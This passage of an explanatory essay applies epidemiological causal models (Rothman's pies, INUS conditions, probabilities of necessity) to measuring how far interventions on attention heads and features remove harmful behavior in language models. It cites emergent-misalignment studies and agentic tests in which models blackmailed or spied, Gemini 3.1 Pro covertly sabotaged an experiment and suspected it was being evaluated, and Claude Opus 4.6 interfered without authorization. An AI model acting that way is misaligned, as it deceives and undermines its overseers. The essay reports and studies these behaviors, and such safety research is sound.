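# Blocking One Cause or Preventing the Outcome: How Much of a Model's Harmful Behavior an Intervention Removes

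## The question and the background it needs

A language model can have more than one internal mechanism that produces the same harmful behavior. Researchers can often find and disable one of them. This makes the behavior rarer, but how much rarer depends on what else in the model can produce it. Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for decades, since most chronic diseases also have several causes, and much of their thinking applies here.

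An experiment from October 2026 shows the usual pattern. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) took a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained it further on risky financial advice. A model trained on bad advice in one narrow field starts to give harmful answers to questions about quite different subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. On nine test prompts, with 16 sampled answers to each, the finance model gave misaligned answers 50.7% of the time (73 of 144). Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of five of its 576 attention heads, the units that move information from one word to another, with the output of the same heads in the original model. The rate fell to 12.5% (18 of 144).

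Intervening on ten random sets of heads, matched to the chosen set layer by layer, left the rate of misaligned answers at 55.3% on average, so the five chosen heads do matter. But removing their harmful contribution still left one answer in eight misaligned. The same intervention lowered the rate from 41.7% to 11.1% in a second model, trained on extreme-sports advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in a third, trained on bad medical advice.

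Blocking a cause is easy to confuse with preventing the outcome. Here, the cause is blocked if the five heads no longer contribute what the harmful training taught them, and the outcome is prevented if the model no longer gives misaligned answers. In the finance model, the cause is blocked by construction, but the model still gives misaligned answers. The difference is obvious when the rate of misaligned answers is 12.5%, but much harder to notice when the rate on the test prompts falls to nearly zero and the model could still give misaligned answers to other prompts or after more training.

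The experiment doesn't show why 18 bad answers remained. The five heads may be part of a larger mechanism that still works, more weakly, without them, or the model may have a second mechanism that never needed them. The harmful training had adjusted attention and other parts throughout the model, so either is possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists this as a general limitation of the field. An analysis may find a real causal pathway and miss others, and it is then hard to tell whether that pathway is enough by itself or is one of several.

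### What happens inside a model during a run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Inside the model, each token starts as a long list of numbers. The layers (36 of them in Haseeb and Tahir's Qwen model) run in order, and each one computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. At any depth, the list therefore equals the starting numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the numbers at any point in a run activations.

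A layer has two main kinds of parts, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so the computation at one word can use what came earlier. MLPs transform the information at each position separately and often supply remembered facts. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) list several scales at which researchers can intervene: whole layers, single heads, single neurons (a neuron is one number in the lists of numbers a layer computes) and directions.

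Because the design is additive, two parts can add much the same thing to the common total. Removing one of them to eliminate a behavior leaves the other's contribution in place.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list of activations, such as a lot of the first number and less of the second. Such a pattern is called a direction, and the activations at a given moment can contain a lot of it or hardly any. When the amount tracks a recognizable concept, and changing the amount changes the model's behavior to match, researchers call the direction a feature.

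There is more than one way to find them. Haseeb and Tahir averaged the activations over 50 misaligned answers and over 50 aligned ones, subtracted one average from the other, and looked for the heads that pushed the model furthest along the resulting direction. Other groups use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2.1 million directions, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly control emergent misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally dubious characters, and several others relate to sarcasm. Adding any one of the ten made the original model more misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models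 less so. Finding ten such directions makes a single cause look less likely but doesn't rule one out, since all ten could act through the same later parts of the model.

### Ablation, steering and training penalties

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its contribution during a run with zero, its average value, or its value on another input. They can also ablate a direction by subtracting however much of that pattern the activations contain. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this in Llama 3.3 70B to study a harmless behavior that is easy to count, asking for clarification instead of answering a request. Removing one direction at every layer reduced the behavior from 21 of 50 items to 9. On a second set of items, removing a closely related direction reduced it from 23 of 50 to 5. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. Jalal-Kamali concludes that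 the direction accounts for most but not all of the behavior, which is about the strongest conclusion such numbers can support.

The effect of removing a misalignment direction can depend on which model the direction came from. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed a direction taken from a sister model trained on insecure code, the share rose to 15.28%. Perhaps this ablation removed something that had been suppressing the misaligned behavior.

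Activation patching is closely related to ablation. The researcher copies a component's internal values from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Haseeb and Tahir found their attention heads by copying the values of 368 candidates, one at a time, from the misaligned model into the original. They then tested the best five by copying the original's values into the misaligned model.

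The field's vocabulary does not help distinguish blocking one cause from preventing the outcome. Barez and colleagues define a "necessity score" as the fraction of a behavior lost under ablation. By that measure, the five finance heads would score about 0.75. But a cause is ordinarily called necessary only if the outcome cannot occur without it, and the model still gave 18 misaligned answers without these heads' harmful contribution.

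Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, whereas ablation removes one. The researcher chooses the direction and how strongly to add it. Adding it too strongly makes the answers incoherent, so researchers often accept only settings that keep incoherent answers to 10% or less. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on bad medical advice and then steered it. Turning up a single feature, linked to claims about being an assistant, cut its misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%.

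That is a very large effect, but the feature does not produce misalignment. The harmful training had weakened it, and Vetter and colleagues turned it back up. Strong suppression by steering therefore doesn't prove that anyone has found what was producing the behavior. Nor does a feature's ability to induce misalignment prove that turning it down will suppress misalignment. In two of their four models, the feature that best induced misalignment when turned up failed to suppress it across all the training domains when turned down.

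Steering also has an advantage as a test. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers it to ablation because several features may carry the same information, so removing one hardly changes the behavior, while amplifying one still has a visible effect. This is a fair reason to use steering to learn what a feature can do. But someone measuring how much of a behavior a defense removes needs to know about the remaining features that sustain the behavior after ablation.

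Ablation and steering leave the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, whereas a training penalty affects the weights. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) first identifies a small set of features that control misalignment, then trains the model on bad advice while a frozen copy of the original processes the same text. The training objective gets worse whenever one of these features moves past its level in the frozen copy toward misalignment, while movement the other way is not penalized. Training therefore tends to find solutions that leave those features where they were. Averaged over six fields of bad advice, a strong penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%, and the model still learned its narrow task almost as well as without the penalty. The misalignment can return under prolonged training.

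### Behavior as a rate

The same model can answer the same prompt harmlessly once and harmfully the next time, because a program draws each token at random. A harmful run is one run of a model on one input in which the behavior under study occurs. Researchers measure the percentage of runs that are harmful.

Vetter and colleagues put eight open-ended questions to each model and sampled 30 answers to each, 240 in all. A second language model, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The drop they report, from 22.92% to 1.67%, is from 55 misaligned answers to 4. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It takes the questions that a model first answers correctly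 and reports the share on which the model switches to a wrong answer after the user objects.

A model's rate of harmful behavior depends on the prompts used to measure it. Haseeb and Tahir's finance model had a rate of 50.7% on the nine final prompts but 34.5% on a broader set of 168. A three-quarters reduction on those nine prompts may therefore not hold on the target distribution, the mix of inputs and conditions on which a defense has to work.

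The judge also makes errors. Vetter and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar set-up, in which the judge agreed with two human annotators on whether an answer was misaligned in 91% and 93% of cases. Li and colleagues compared judge and human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. This is good enough to tell a rate of 50% from one of 12%, but it is less reliable when few misaligned answers remain. If 4 answers in 240 remain, ordinary disagreement between judge and human could account for all of them, or the judge could have missed as many again, so somebody has to read the answers. Wang and colleagues read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model that they called misaligned.

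### What epidemiology has to offer

Vineis and Kriebel (2006), in *Causal models in epidemiology*, contrast two kinds of disease. Smallpox has one necessary cause, a virus, and mass vaccination eliminated it. Cancer and heart disease mostly have no single exposure that lies behind every case. Epidemiologists commonly picture such diseases with Kenneth Rothman's causal "pies", each a complete set of conditions that is enough to cause the disease. Blocking one condition then fails to prevent the disease if there is another complete set that doesn't include it. Similarly, blocking one mechanism for misaligned answers in a model would not prevent them if a second mechanism could also produce them.

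Health authorities also want to know how much of the cancer burden to attribute to a given exposure at work. This can mean the share of cases that the exposure helped to cause, which epidemiologists call the etiologic fraction, or the share that would not have occurred without it, which they call the excess fraction. The two shares differ when some patients had two complete sets of causes at once, one that included the exposure and one that did not. The exposure helped to cause the cancer in these patients, but they would have developed it anyway. Vineis and Kriebel warn that any division of cases among causes is uncertain when the other conditions in a causal set are unknown, and that the contributions of interacting causes cannot simply be added up.

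Research on model internals has already borrowed from epidemiology. Mueller and colleagues organize their survey around the indirect effect, which compares a normal run with a run on the same input in which one internal part takes a different value. One source they cite for the idea is a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. But no published study seems to have applied the whole theory of multiple sufficient causes to the inside of a language model.

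The main advantage of studying models rather than patients is that a researcher can repeat the same case with one thing changed. A patient who smoked for thirty years cannot live those years again without smoking. Vineis and Kriebel remark that for epidemiologists, the comparison with what would otherwise have happened is typically only a "thought experiment", since they cannot randomize most exposures. A researcher can run a model again on the same prompt with five heads changed and everything else the same. Haseeb and Tahir even matched the random seeds across conditions. The repetition is still imperfect, because once the altered model produces a different word, the remaining random draws apply to a different text, and two matched runs can differ by chance. Over many runs, however, the comparison directly measures how the rate changes when one part changes, which epidemiologists usually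 have to infer from different groups of people.

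## Sufficient, component and necessary causes

Rothman published his pie model in 1976, and epidemiology courses still teach it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains the idea with a light switch. The light comes on when several conditions hold together, and flipping the switch is only one of them. Flipping it does nothing if a storm has brought down the power lines or the bulb has burned out. The switch seems to be the cause because it is usually the last thing to change.

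Each pie is a sufficient cause, a minimal set of conditions that together produce the disease, and each slice is a component cause, one condition in the set. The disease occurs as soon as any pie is complete. A slice can belong to one, some or all of a disease's pies. A slice that belongs to all of them is a necessary cause, because no pie can be complete without it.

Smoking is a slice in some of the pies for lung cancer. Many smokers never get the disease, so those pies must have other slices too, such as a genetic susceptibility. The slices of a pie don't have to act at the same time. In Rothman and Greenland's example, one pie for a broken hip includes both a head injury that damages someone's balance and an icy path on which that person slips many years later.

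A cause can therefore be worth blocking even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Blocking it prevents every case in which all the complete pies contain it, and leaves the rest. The number of cases prevented depends on how common the other slices are. Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023), in *Sufficient component cause simulations*, simulate a population in which low education leads to dementia only in people who also have a second condition, which 6% of people have. Independently of that condition, 10% of people get dementia whatever their education. The risk of dementia is then 15.4% with low education and 10% without it. If 30% of people had the second condition, the risk with low education would be 37%, even though education would work in the same way. Similarly, a mechanism in a language model that hardly matters on one set of prompts may matter a great deal on another.

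### The logical form

VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, write the model as a formula. If D is the outcome and each M is a sufficient cause, then

D = M₁ or M₂ or … or Mₙ,

where each M is true only if all its components are true. The outcome is an OR of ANDs. Designers of digital circuits use the same form, and they have a standard procedure for finding the smallest sets of conditions that matter.

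VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures*, prove that every pattern of yes-or-no outcomes has a set of pies that reproduces it. One such set has a pie for each combination of factors under which the outcome occurs. The pie model is therefore a way of describing causes, and no finding about a language model could show it to be false. A specific claim made with it can still be false, such as the claim that two components share a pie.

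Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that one can also draw pies for the absence of the outcome. A run is harmless if every harmful pie lacks at least one slice, so a complete defense needs a blocking set, which is a set of components that includes at least one from every sufficient cause.

The philosopher Mackie reached much the same form eleven years before Rothman. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) asks what experts mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. On Mackie's account, they mean that the short circuit was a needed part of a set of conditions that was enough for the fire, but was not the only set that could have produced it. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. It was not sufficient either, since there would have been no fire without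 something flammable nearby, or with a working sprinkler in the right place. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, the fire occurs if and only if (AX or Y), where A is the short circuit, X is everything else in its set, and Y stands for all the other sets.

An absence can be a slice, as the missing sprinkler was. Language models plausibly have slices like this too. For example, harmful training had weakened the assistant feature that Vetter and colleagues turned back up, and that weakness is the same kind of negative condition.

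Mackie adds a requirement that the pie diagrams lack. When we say that A caused the fire, we are usually claiming that no sufficient set without A was present at the time. If the stove had overturned at the same moment as the short circuit, neither would meet this requirement, but a cause that belonged to both sets would. Mackie's example is a cricketer who keeps wicket and also bats well. He gets injured, so he doesn't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury led to both, so it caused the defeat. Two mechanisms in a model could similarly share an early component, and disabling that component would then stop both.

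### An example with 1,000 runs

Suppose that researchers run a model 1,000 times and find 200 harmful runs. The model has two mechanisms for the behavior, A and B, and each is enough by itself. The numbers are invented:

| | B complete | B not complete |
|---|---|---|
| A complete | 60 harmful runs | 90 harmful runs |
| A not complete | 50 harmful runs | 800 harmless runs |

Mechanism A is complete in 150 runs and B in 110. If the two were independent, both would be complete in only 16 or 17 runs. Both are complete in 60, so inputs that complete one mechanism tend to complete the other. This seems a natural assumption for two mechanisms that produce the same behavior.

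Suppose also that disabling one mechanism doesn't change the other. Disabling A then makes 90 harmful runs harmless and leaves 110 harmful. Kezios and Hayes-Larson set out epidemiologists' names for these groups. The 110 runs are "doomed", since they are harmful with or without A. The 90 are "causal", since they are harmful only with A, and the 800 are "immune". A fourth type, "preventive", would here mean a run that is harmful only without A. The example has none, but real models may. Li and colleagues removed a misalignment direction taken from a sister model and saw misaligned answers become more common.

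In 60 of the 1,000 runs, both mechanisms are complete, so disabling only one prevents none of the 60 harmful answers. This is overdetermination, and by Mackie's standard neither mechanism caused the harmful answer in those runs. It differs from joint causation, in which two factors are components of the same sufficient cause. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 people in which smoking and a second factor jointly cause 21 of 35 cases. Because those 21 cases require both factors, removing smoking alone prevents all of them.

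### What the slices are in a language model

Three kinds of conditions decide whether a run is harmful: the input, the model's internal components and chance. For a sycophantic answer, the input condition might be that the user has stated a mistaken opinion. The internal conditions might be a few attention heads that carry this opinion forward and a feature that favors agreement. The chance condition might be that the program happens to sample "Yes" as the first word, which leads the rest of the answer to agree with the user.

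The input affects behavior through the internal components, so the pies come in levels. Kezios and Hayes-Larson draw pies this way when one cause leads to another. In their example, a poor childhood helps to complete a pie for low education, which can itself be a slice in a pie for dementia. In a language model, the prompt and some early components complete a pie for the activity of a later feature, and this feature is a slice in a pie for the behavior. Changing the prompt may keep a mechanism inactive but doesn't remove it, because a mechanism consists only of internal components.

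VanderWeele and Richardson's mathematics assumes that each individual has a definite outcome under every combination of causes. A prompt alone has only a rate at which the outcome occurs, but researchers can meet the assumption by treating a prompt together with a fixed random seed as the individual. The mathematics also assumes that what happens to one individual doesn't affect another. This holds for separate runs of a model, but not for a vaccine trial, where one person's vaccination also protects the neighbors.

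Which component causes a researcher notices depends on what the researcher varies. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. The trait requires both the genes and the corn. Similarly, a researcher who tries many prompts on one model will tend to find causes in the prompts, and a researcher who gives the same prompts to differently trained models will tend to find them in the training. Neither researcher will detect the effect of a model component that is equally active in every run unless they change it on purpose, as in ablation.

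### Triggers that are each enough

Some of the best-known examples of input causes come from tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up on 2025 experiments in which models from many developers took harmful actions in simulated workplaces, including blackmail and corporate espionage. A conflict between the agent's goal and its company's plans was enough to cause harmful acts in many of those models, and so was a threat to replace the agent. Neither trigger was therefore a necessary cause, and removing one from the scenario would have left the other.

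"Enough" here means enough given everything else in the scenario. An agent can't blackmail anyone without compromising information and a way to send a message, so these are component causes too. The two triggers may also share one mechanism, activating the same internal components, much as switches on two floors can control the same staircase lamp. Only examining the model's internals could show whether they do.

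Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behavior on the original blackmail tests. If a model now behaves well with both triggers present, its developers have dealt with both routes in that scenario, whether or not the routes share components. Other scenarios can supply other component causes. In the newer tests, Lynch and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that it was working on an experiment to which it had already objected. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, interfered openly in 8, and did not interfere in one. All 20 runs used the same scenario, so small differences that arose during the runs must have led to the different outcomes. Not all of these differences came from random sampling in the tested model, since a second AI system simulated the environment and could vary what it wrote.

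### The same outcomes fit different pies

VanderWeele and Robins show that even complete knowledge of the outcomes may not identify the pies. They imagine two poisons. The first alone stops the heart, the second alone stops the breathing, and the two together destroy the nervous system. Someone who knows only who dies could draw two pies, one for each poison, but there are actually three causal mechanisms, one of which operates only when both poisons are present. Both descriptions predict the same deaths, so choosing between them requires knowing how the poisons work.

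The 60 runs in the example have the same ambiguity. A and B may both operate there as they do elsewhere, or they may interfere with each other when both are active, and some third process may produce the harmful answer. Disabling A, B or both would give the same results in either case.

The ambiguity can also be about which factors belong in the same pie. VanderWeele and Richardson describe a case with three factors where the outcome occurs if exactly one of the second and third is present, or if all three are. One set of pies that fits this case puts the first and second factors together in a pie, while another puts the first and third together instead. Both sets predict the same outcomes, so data on outcomes cannot show which is correct.

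*Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* describes the problem as one of counting. With two yes-or-no factors there are nine possible kinds of pie, because each factor can be present, absent or irrelevant in a pie. An experiment on two factors measures only four risks, one for each combination, which is too few to determine nine unknowns.

Language models have an advantage here because researchers can examine the process between the cause and the outcome, which a table of outcomes doesn't show. Just as a coroner can tell heart failure from nerve damage, a researcher can check whether the activations in the 60 runs resemble those in the runs where only A or only B is complete.

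### Degrees, and the size of a component

The standard pie model treats causes and outcomes as either present or absent. Harmful behavior and component activity both come in degrees, so researchers have to choose cutoffs, and those choices affect the pies. For example, two attention heads might each push an answer 0.6 of a unit toward misalignment, with the pushes adding up. If an answer counts as misaligned above 1 unit, both heads are needed, and they are slices of one pie. If the cutoff is 0.5, either head is enough, and there are two pies, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore report the cutoff with any conclusion about which causes are sufficient, and ideally check whether the conclusion holds at a different one.

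The definition of harmful behavior can greatly change the measured rate. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time. Its rate of harmful behavior is 65% if any unauthorized interference counts, and zero if only covert sabotage does.

The size of a component is also a choice. Mackie notes in a footnote that a set of conditions may be minimal at one level of analysis and not at another. Suppose a behavior needs any four of five heads. If each head is a component, there are five pies of four slices each, no head is necessary, and ablating any single head leaves the behavior intact. If the group of five is one component, there is a single pie and the group is necessary. Including an intermediate step can also change the pies. VanderWeele and Richardson give an example in which two factors together switch on a third, which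 then produces the outcome by itself. The first two share a pie only if the third is left out of the analysis, because the third makes up a pie by itself when it is included.

Anyone can find a necessary cause by making the component large enough. Rothman and Greenland recall a widely publicized claim from 1960 that as much as 90% of cancer has environmental causes. They call this an underestimate because, if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, it is part of every sufficient cause and the figure is 100% for any disease. In the same way, the residual stream is a necessary cause of everything a language model does. Finding that a component is necessary is useful only if the component is small enough to remove without wrecking the rest of the model.

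### One label for several behaviors

A behavior can also seem to have several causes because its label covers several behaviors. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied two behaviors that people call sycophancy: agreeing with a user's false claim and heaping praise on the user. They also studied genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true. They used simple sums and facts that the models could demonstrably get right, and found a direction for each behavior by subtracting average activations, as Haseeb and Tahir did for misalignment.

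In the early layers of the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was largely separate from both throughout.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the model along each direction. Averaged over layers, steering toward false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and changed neither of the other two behaviors by more than 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in a Llama model, where steering for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9. On harder questions, in which users repeat common misconceptions, steering could still change the agreement behaviors separately, though less selectively.

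This is good evidence that a model can flatter without agreeing with false claims, or agree with them without flattering. It is weaker evidence about what produces sycophancy in ordinary use. In the main experiments, the models almost never agreed with false claims before steering, so the researchers increased false agreement and praise rather than reducing them. They also removed each behavior's directions, but mainly measured whether the behaviors could still be told apart in the activations, rather than whether the models stopped showing them.

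Suppose that "harmful" in the 1,000-run example means sycophantic, and that mechanism A produces flattery while mechanism B produces false agreement. The 60 runs are then answers that contain both. Disabling A removes the flattery from them, but they still count as sycophantic because the false agreement remains. Sycophancy therefore has two sufficient causes, even though each of the two behaviors it covers has only one. A developer who wants neither behavior has to block both mechanisms, so the combined count is the right one for judging a defense against sycophancy as a whole. But that count doesn't show that the model had a second mechanism that produces flattery.

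Conversely, an intervention that reduces every behavior under a label doesn't prove that those behaviors have one cause. Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" successfully without separating its forms. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for each form, so it can shift all the forms at once.

### Testing whether two causes share a pie

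Although outcomes don't determine the full set of pies, they can sometimes prove that two causes belong to the same one. The test needs an experiment with four conditions: both causes present, only the first, only the second, and neither. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that if

risk with both > risk with only the first + risk with only the second,

then every set of pies that fits the facts has at least one pie containing both causes.

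Suppose no pie contains both causes, and consider any run that is harmful when both are present. Some pie is complete in that run, and it lacks at least one of the two causes. If the experimenter removes that cause and keeps the other, the pie is still complete and the run is still harmful. So every run that is harmful with both causes is also harmful with only the first or with only the second, and the risk with both can't exceed the sum of the risks with each alone.

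Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer that pass this test, if the differences in rates are causal. The rate is 4 cases per 100,000 people per year among smokers who don't drink alcohol, 3 among drinkers who don't smoke, and 12 among people who do both. Since 12 is more than the sum of the other two rates, 7, smoking and alcohol must act together in some of the cases among people who do both.

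The test assumes that nothing else differs systematically between the four conditions. A researcher can ensure this for triggers by writing matched prompts. The assumption is less secure for internal components, because ablation can affect more than its target.

An easier version of the test adds back the risk with neither cause:

risk with both − risk with only the first − risk with only the second + risk with neither > 0.

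In the cancer example, people who do neither have a rate of 1, so the result is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6. This version detects more cases of joint action, but it also requires that neither cause ever prevents the outcome in anyone, which is a strong assumption for language models. A second trigger might make a scenario look so contrived that the model treats it as a test and behaves well. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation.

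Suppose a goal conflict alone leads to harmful acts in 20% of runs, a threat of replacement alone in 30%, and both together in 70%. The combined rate is higher than the sum of the separate rates, so some runs must turn harmful only when both triggers are present, even though each trigger is enough by itself in other runs. But if each trigger alone led to harmful acts in 60% of runs, the combined rate could never exceed the sum, which would be 120%. A combined rate that doesn't exceed the sum therefore doesn't show that two causes work separately.

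In the 1,000-run example, the model produces 200 harmful runs with both mechanisms intact, 150 with only A, 110 with only B and none with neither. The easier test gives 200 − 150 − 110 + 0 = −60, and both mechanisms are complete in exactly 60 runs. A negative result is a sign of overdetermination. In a real model, its size would give only a minimum for the number of overdetermined runs, because any runs that needed both mechanisms would raise the result and offset some of the overlap.

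## What removal tests and activation tests show

A full experiment of this kind requires control over both causes, but researchers often run only part of it. They remove one component and check whether the behavior stops, or activate one and check whether it starts. They then call the component necessary or sufficient, terms that can refer to three different claims.

A component is necessary in a particular run if that run would have been harmless without it. It is necessary for the behavior in general if no harmful run can occur without it, which means it belongs to every sufficient cause. It is sufficient if switching it on produces the behavior, given whatever else is already in place. In the 1,000-run example, mechanism A was necessary in 90 of the harmful runs, and switching it on would be sufficient in any run. Mechanism A was not necessary in general, because 110 runs were still harmful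 without it.

If even one harmful answer persists after A is disabled, A isn't always necessary for harmful answers, but preventing them in any number of test runs doesn't prove that it is. Suppose a researcher happens to test 20 prompts that complete A and never B. Disabling A prevents all 20 harmful answers, and A was necessary in each of those runs, but it isn't necessary in general because B can also produce harmful answers.

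### Removing one component and switching one on

Take two attention heads that contribute to a harmful answer, either as slices of one pie or as two separate pies.

| Active heads | Harmful answer if it needs both (AND) | Harmful answer if either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes |
| only 1 | no | yes |
| only 2 | no | yes |
| neither | no | no |

A removal test starts in the top row, with both heads on. Removing head 1 leaves only head 2, so the harmful answer disappears under AND but remains under OR. An activation test starts in the bottom row, with both heads off. Switching on head 1 does nothing under AND but produces the answer under OR. A researcher who only removes heads, one at a time, will therefore find both heads in an AND but neither head in an OR, and could dismiss two heads that can each produce the harmful answer alone.

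*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) made this point about the two directions of copying values between runs. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". In noising, which is a removal test, the researcher copies a component's values from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether "Rome" goes away. In denoising, which is an activation test, the researcher copies values the other way and checks whether "Rome" appears in the Louvre run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes the two as tests of necessity and sufficiency. The names come from calling the run with the behavior "clean" and the other one "corrupted", which is confusing in safety research because the clean run is the harmful one.

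Both tests can find only components whose values differ between the two prompts. A component that detects English text has nearly the same value in both runs, so copying that value from one run to the other changes little, even if the model couldn't answer without the component.

Denoising can also make a late component look sufficient by itself when it mainly passes on what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary, but denoising shows only the neuron to be sufficient, because its value in the clean run already reflects the head's output. Activating a late component therefore doesn't reveal how many earlier mechanisms feed into it.

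Haseeb and Tahir used an activation test to search for attention heads, so they could have missed a head that has an effect only in combination with another.

Papers often claim more than either test shows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that researchers commonly use a patching experiment to show that changing a set of components changes the behavior, then call that set "the mechanism". This implies that the behavior needs those components and that nothing else could do the same job. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, but say that neither test fully rules out alternative mechanisms, which takes further work.

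Saying that a component was necessary in a particular run is a counterfactual claim about what the same run would have produced without it. Such a claim requires specifying what stays fixed when the component is removed. Rerunning the prompt with the same random seed settles much of this. Defining removal is harder, because the component must still take some value.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

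Necessity and sufficiency can also come in degrees. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities, which for mechanism A in the 1,000-run example come out as follows:

| Quantity | Question | Mechanism A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity (PN) | Of the harmful runs in which A is complete, what share would be harmless without A? | 90 of 150 = 60% |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | Of the harmless runs in which A is not complete, what share would be harmful with A? | 800 of 800 = 100% |
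| Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | Of all runs, what share would be harmful with A and harmless without it? | 890 of 1,000 = 89% |

A researcher doesn't have to classify individual runs to get these numbers. If A never prevents harm in any run, Tian and Pearl show that

PN = (rate of harmful runs − rate with A disabled) / share of runs that are harmful with A complete.

In the example, this is (0.20 − 0.11) / 0.15 = 0.60. Without the assumption, the same three rates may give only a range for PN.

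The PNS of 89% is of little use for judging a defense. Tian and Pearl prove that PNS is a weighted sum of the other two probabilities, here 0.15 × 60% + 0.80 × 100%. Almost all of it comes from the 800 harmless runs, which would turn harmful if someone switched A on. If A were never complete in ordinary use and B still produced its 110 harmful runs, disabling A would prevent nothing, but A's PNS would still be 89%.

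Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, illustrates the AND case with a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. PN is 100% for each, since there is no fire without both. The match's PS is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 100%. Oxygen's PS is roughly the probability that somebody strikes a match, which is very low. A component's PS in an AND therefore depends on how common the other component is.

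In the OR case, the pattern is reversed. Each mechanism has a PS of 100%, and its PN depends on how often the other mechanism is missing. A's PN is 60% because B is missing in 90 of the 150 runs that complete A. With a different mix of prompts, B might be missing in only 10 of those 150 runs, and A's PN would fall to about 7% without any change in A.

Pearl also considers the extreme case where the match and the oxygen are always either both present or both absent. Both then have a PS of zero, because whenever there is no fire, both are missing, and adding only one would not start it. Similarly, if A and B were complete in exactly the same runs, both would have a PN of zero. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered, although together they would account for every harmful run.

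Other papers use the same words for different quantities. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of necessity as the share of outcomes in which the factor is present. Mechanism A is complete in 150 of the 200 harmful runs, so it scores 75%. This score doesn't depend on what would happen without A, so a mechanism can score 100% even if another would always have produced the same harm. Barez and colleagues define the necessity score as the share of the behavior lost under ablation, which would be 45% here. The same 1,000 runs give a necessity of 45%, 60% or 75%, depending on the definition.

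*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies PN and PS to the reasons that language models cite for their own answers, and the two measures also give different results there. In tests on two tasks, the order in which Claude Sonnet 5 listed its reasons had a correlation of 0.57 with their measured necessity on both tasks, but the correlation with sufficiency was 0.70 on one task and 0.27 on the other.

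### Searching a whole model for AND and OR

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that accounts for a behavior. Automated searches for circuits often start with the full model and discard the connections that make no difference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why such a search loses part of every OR.

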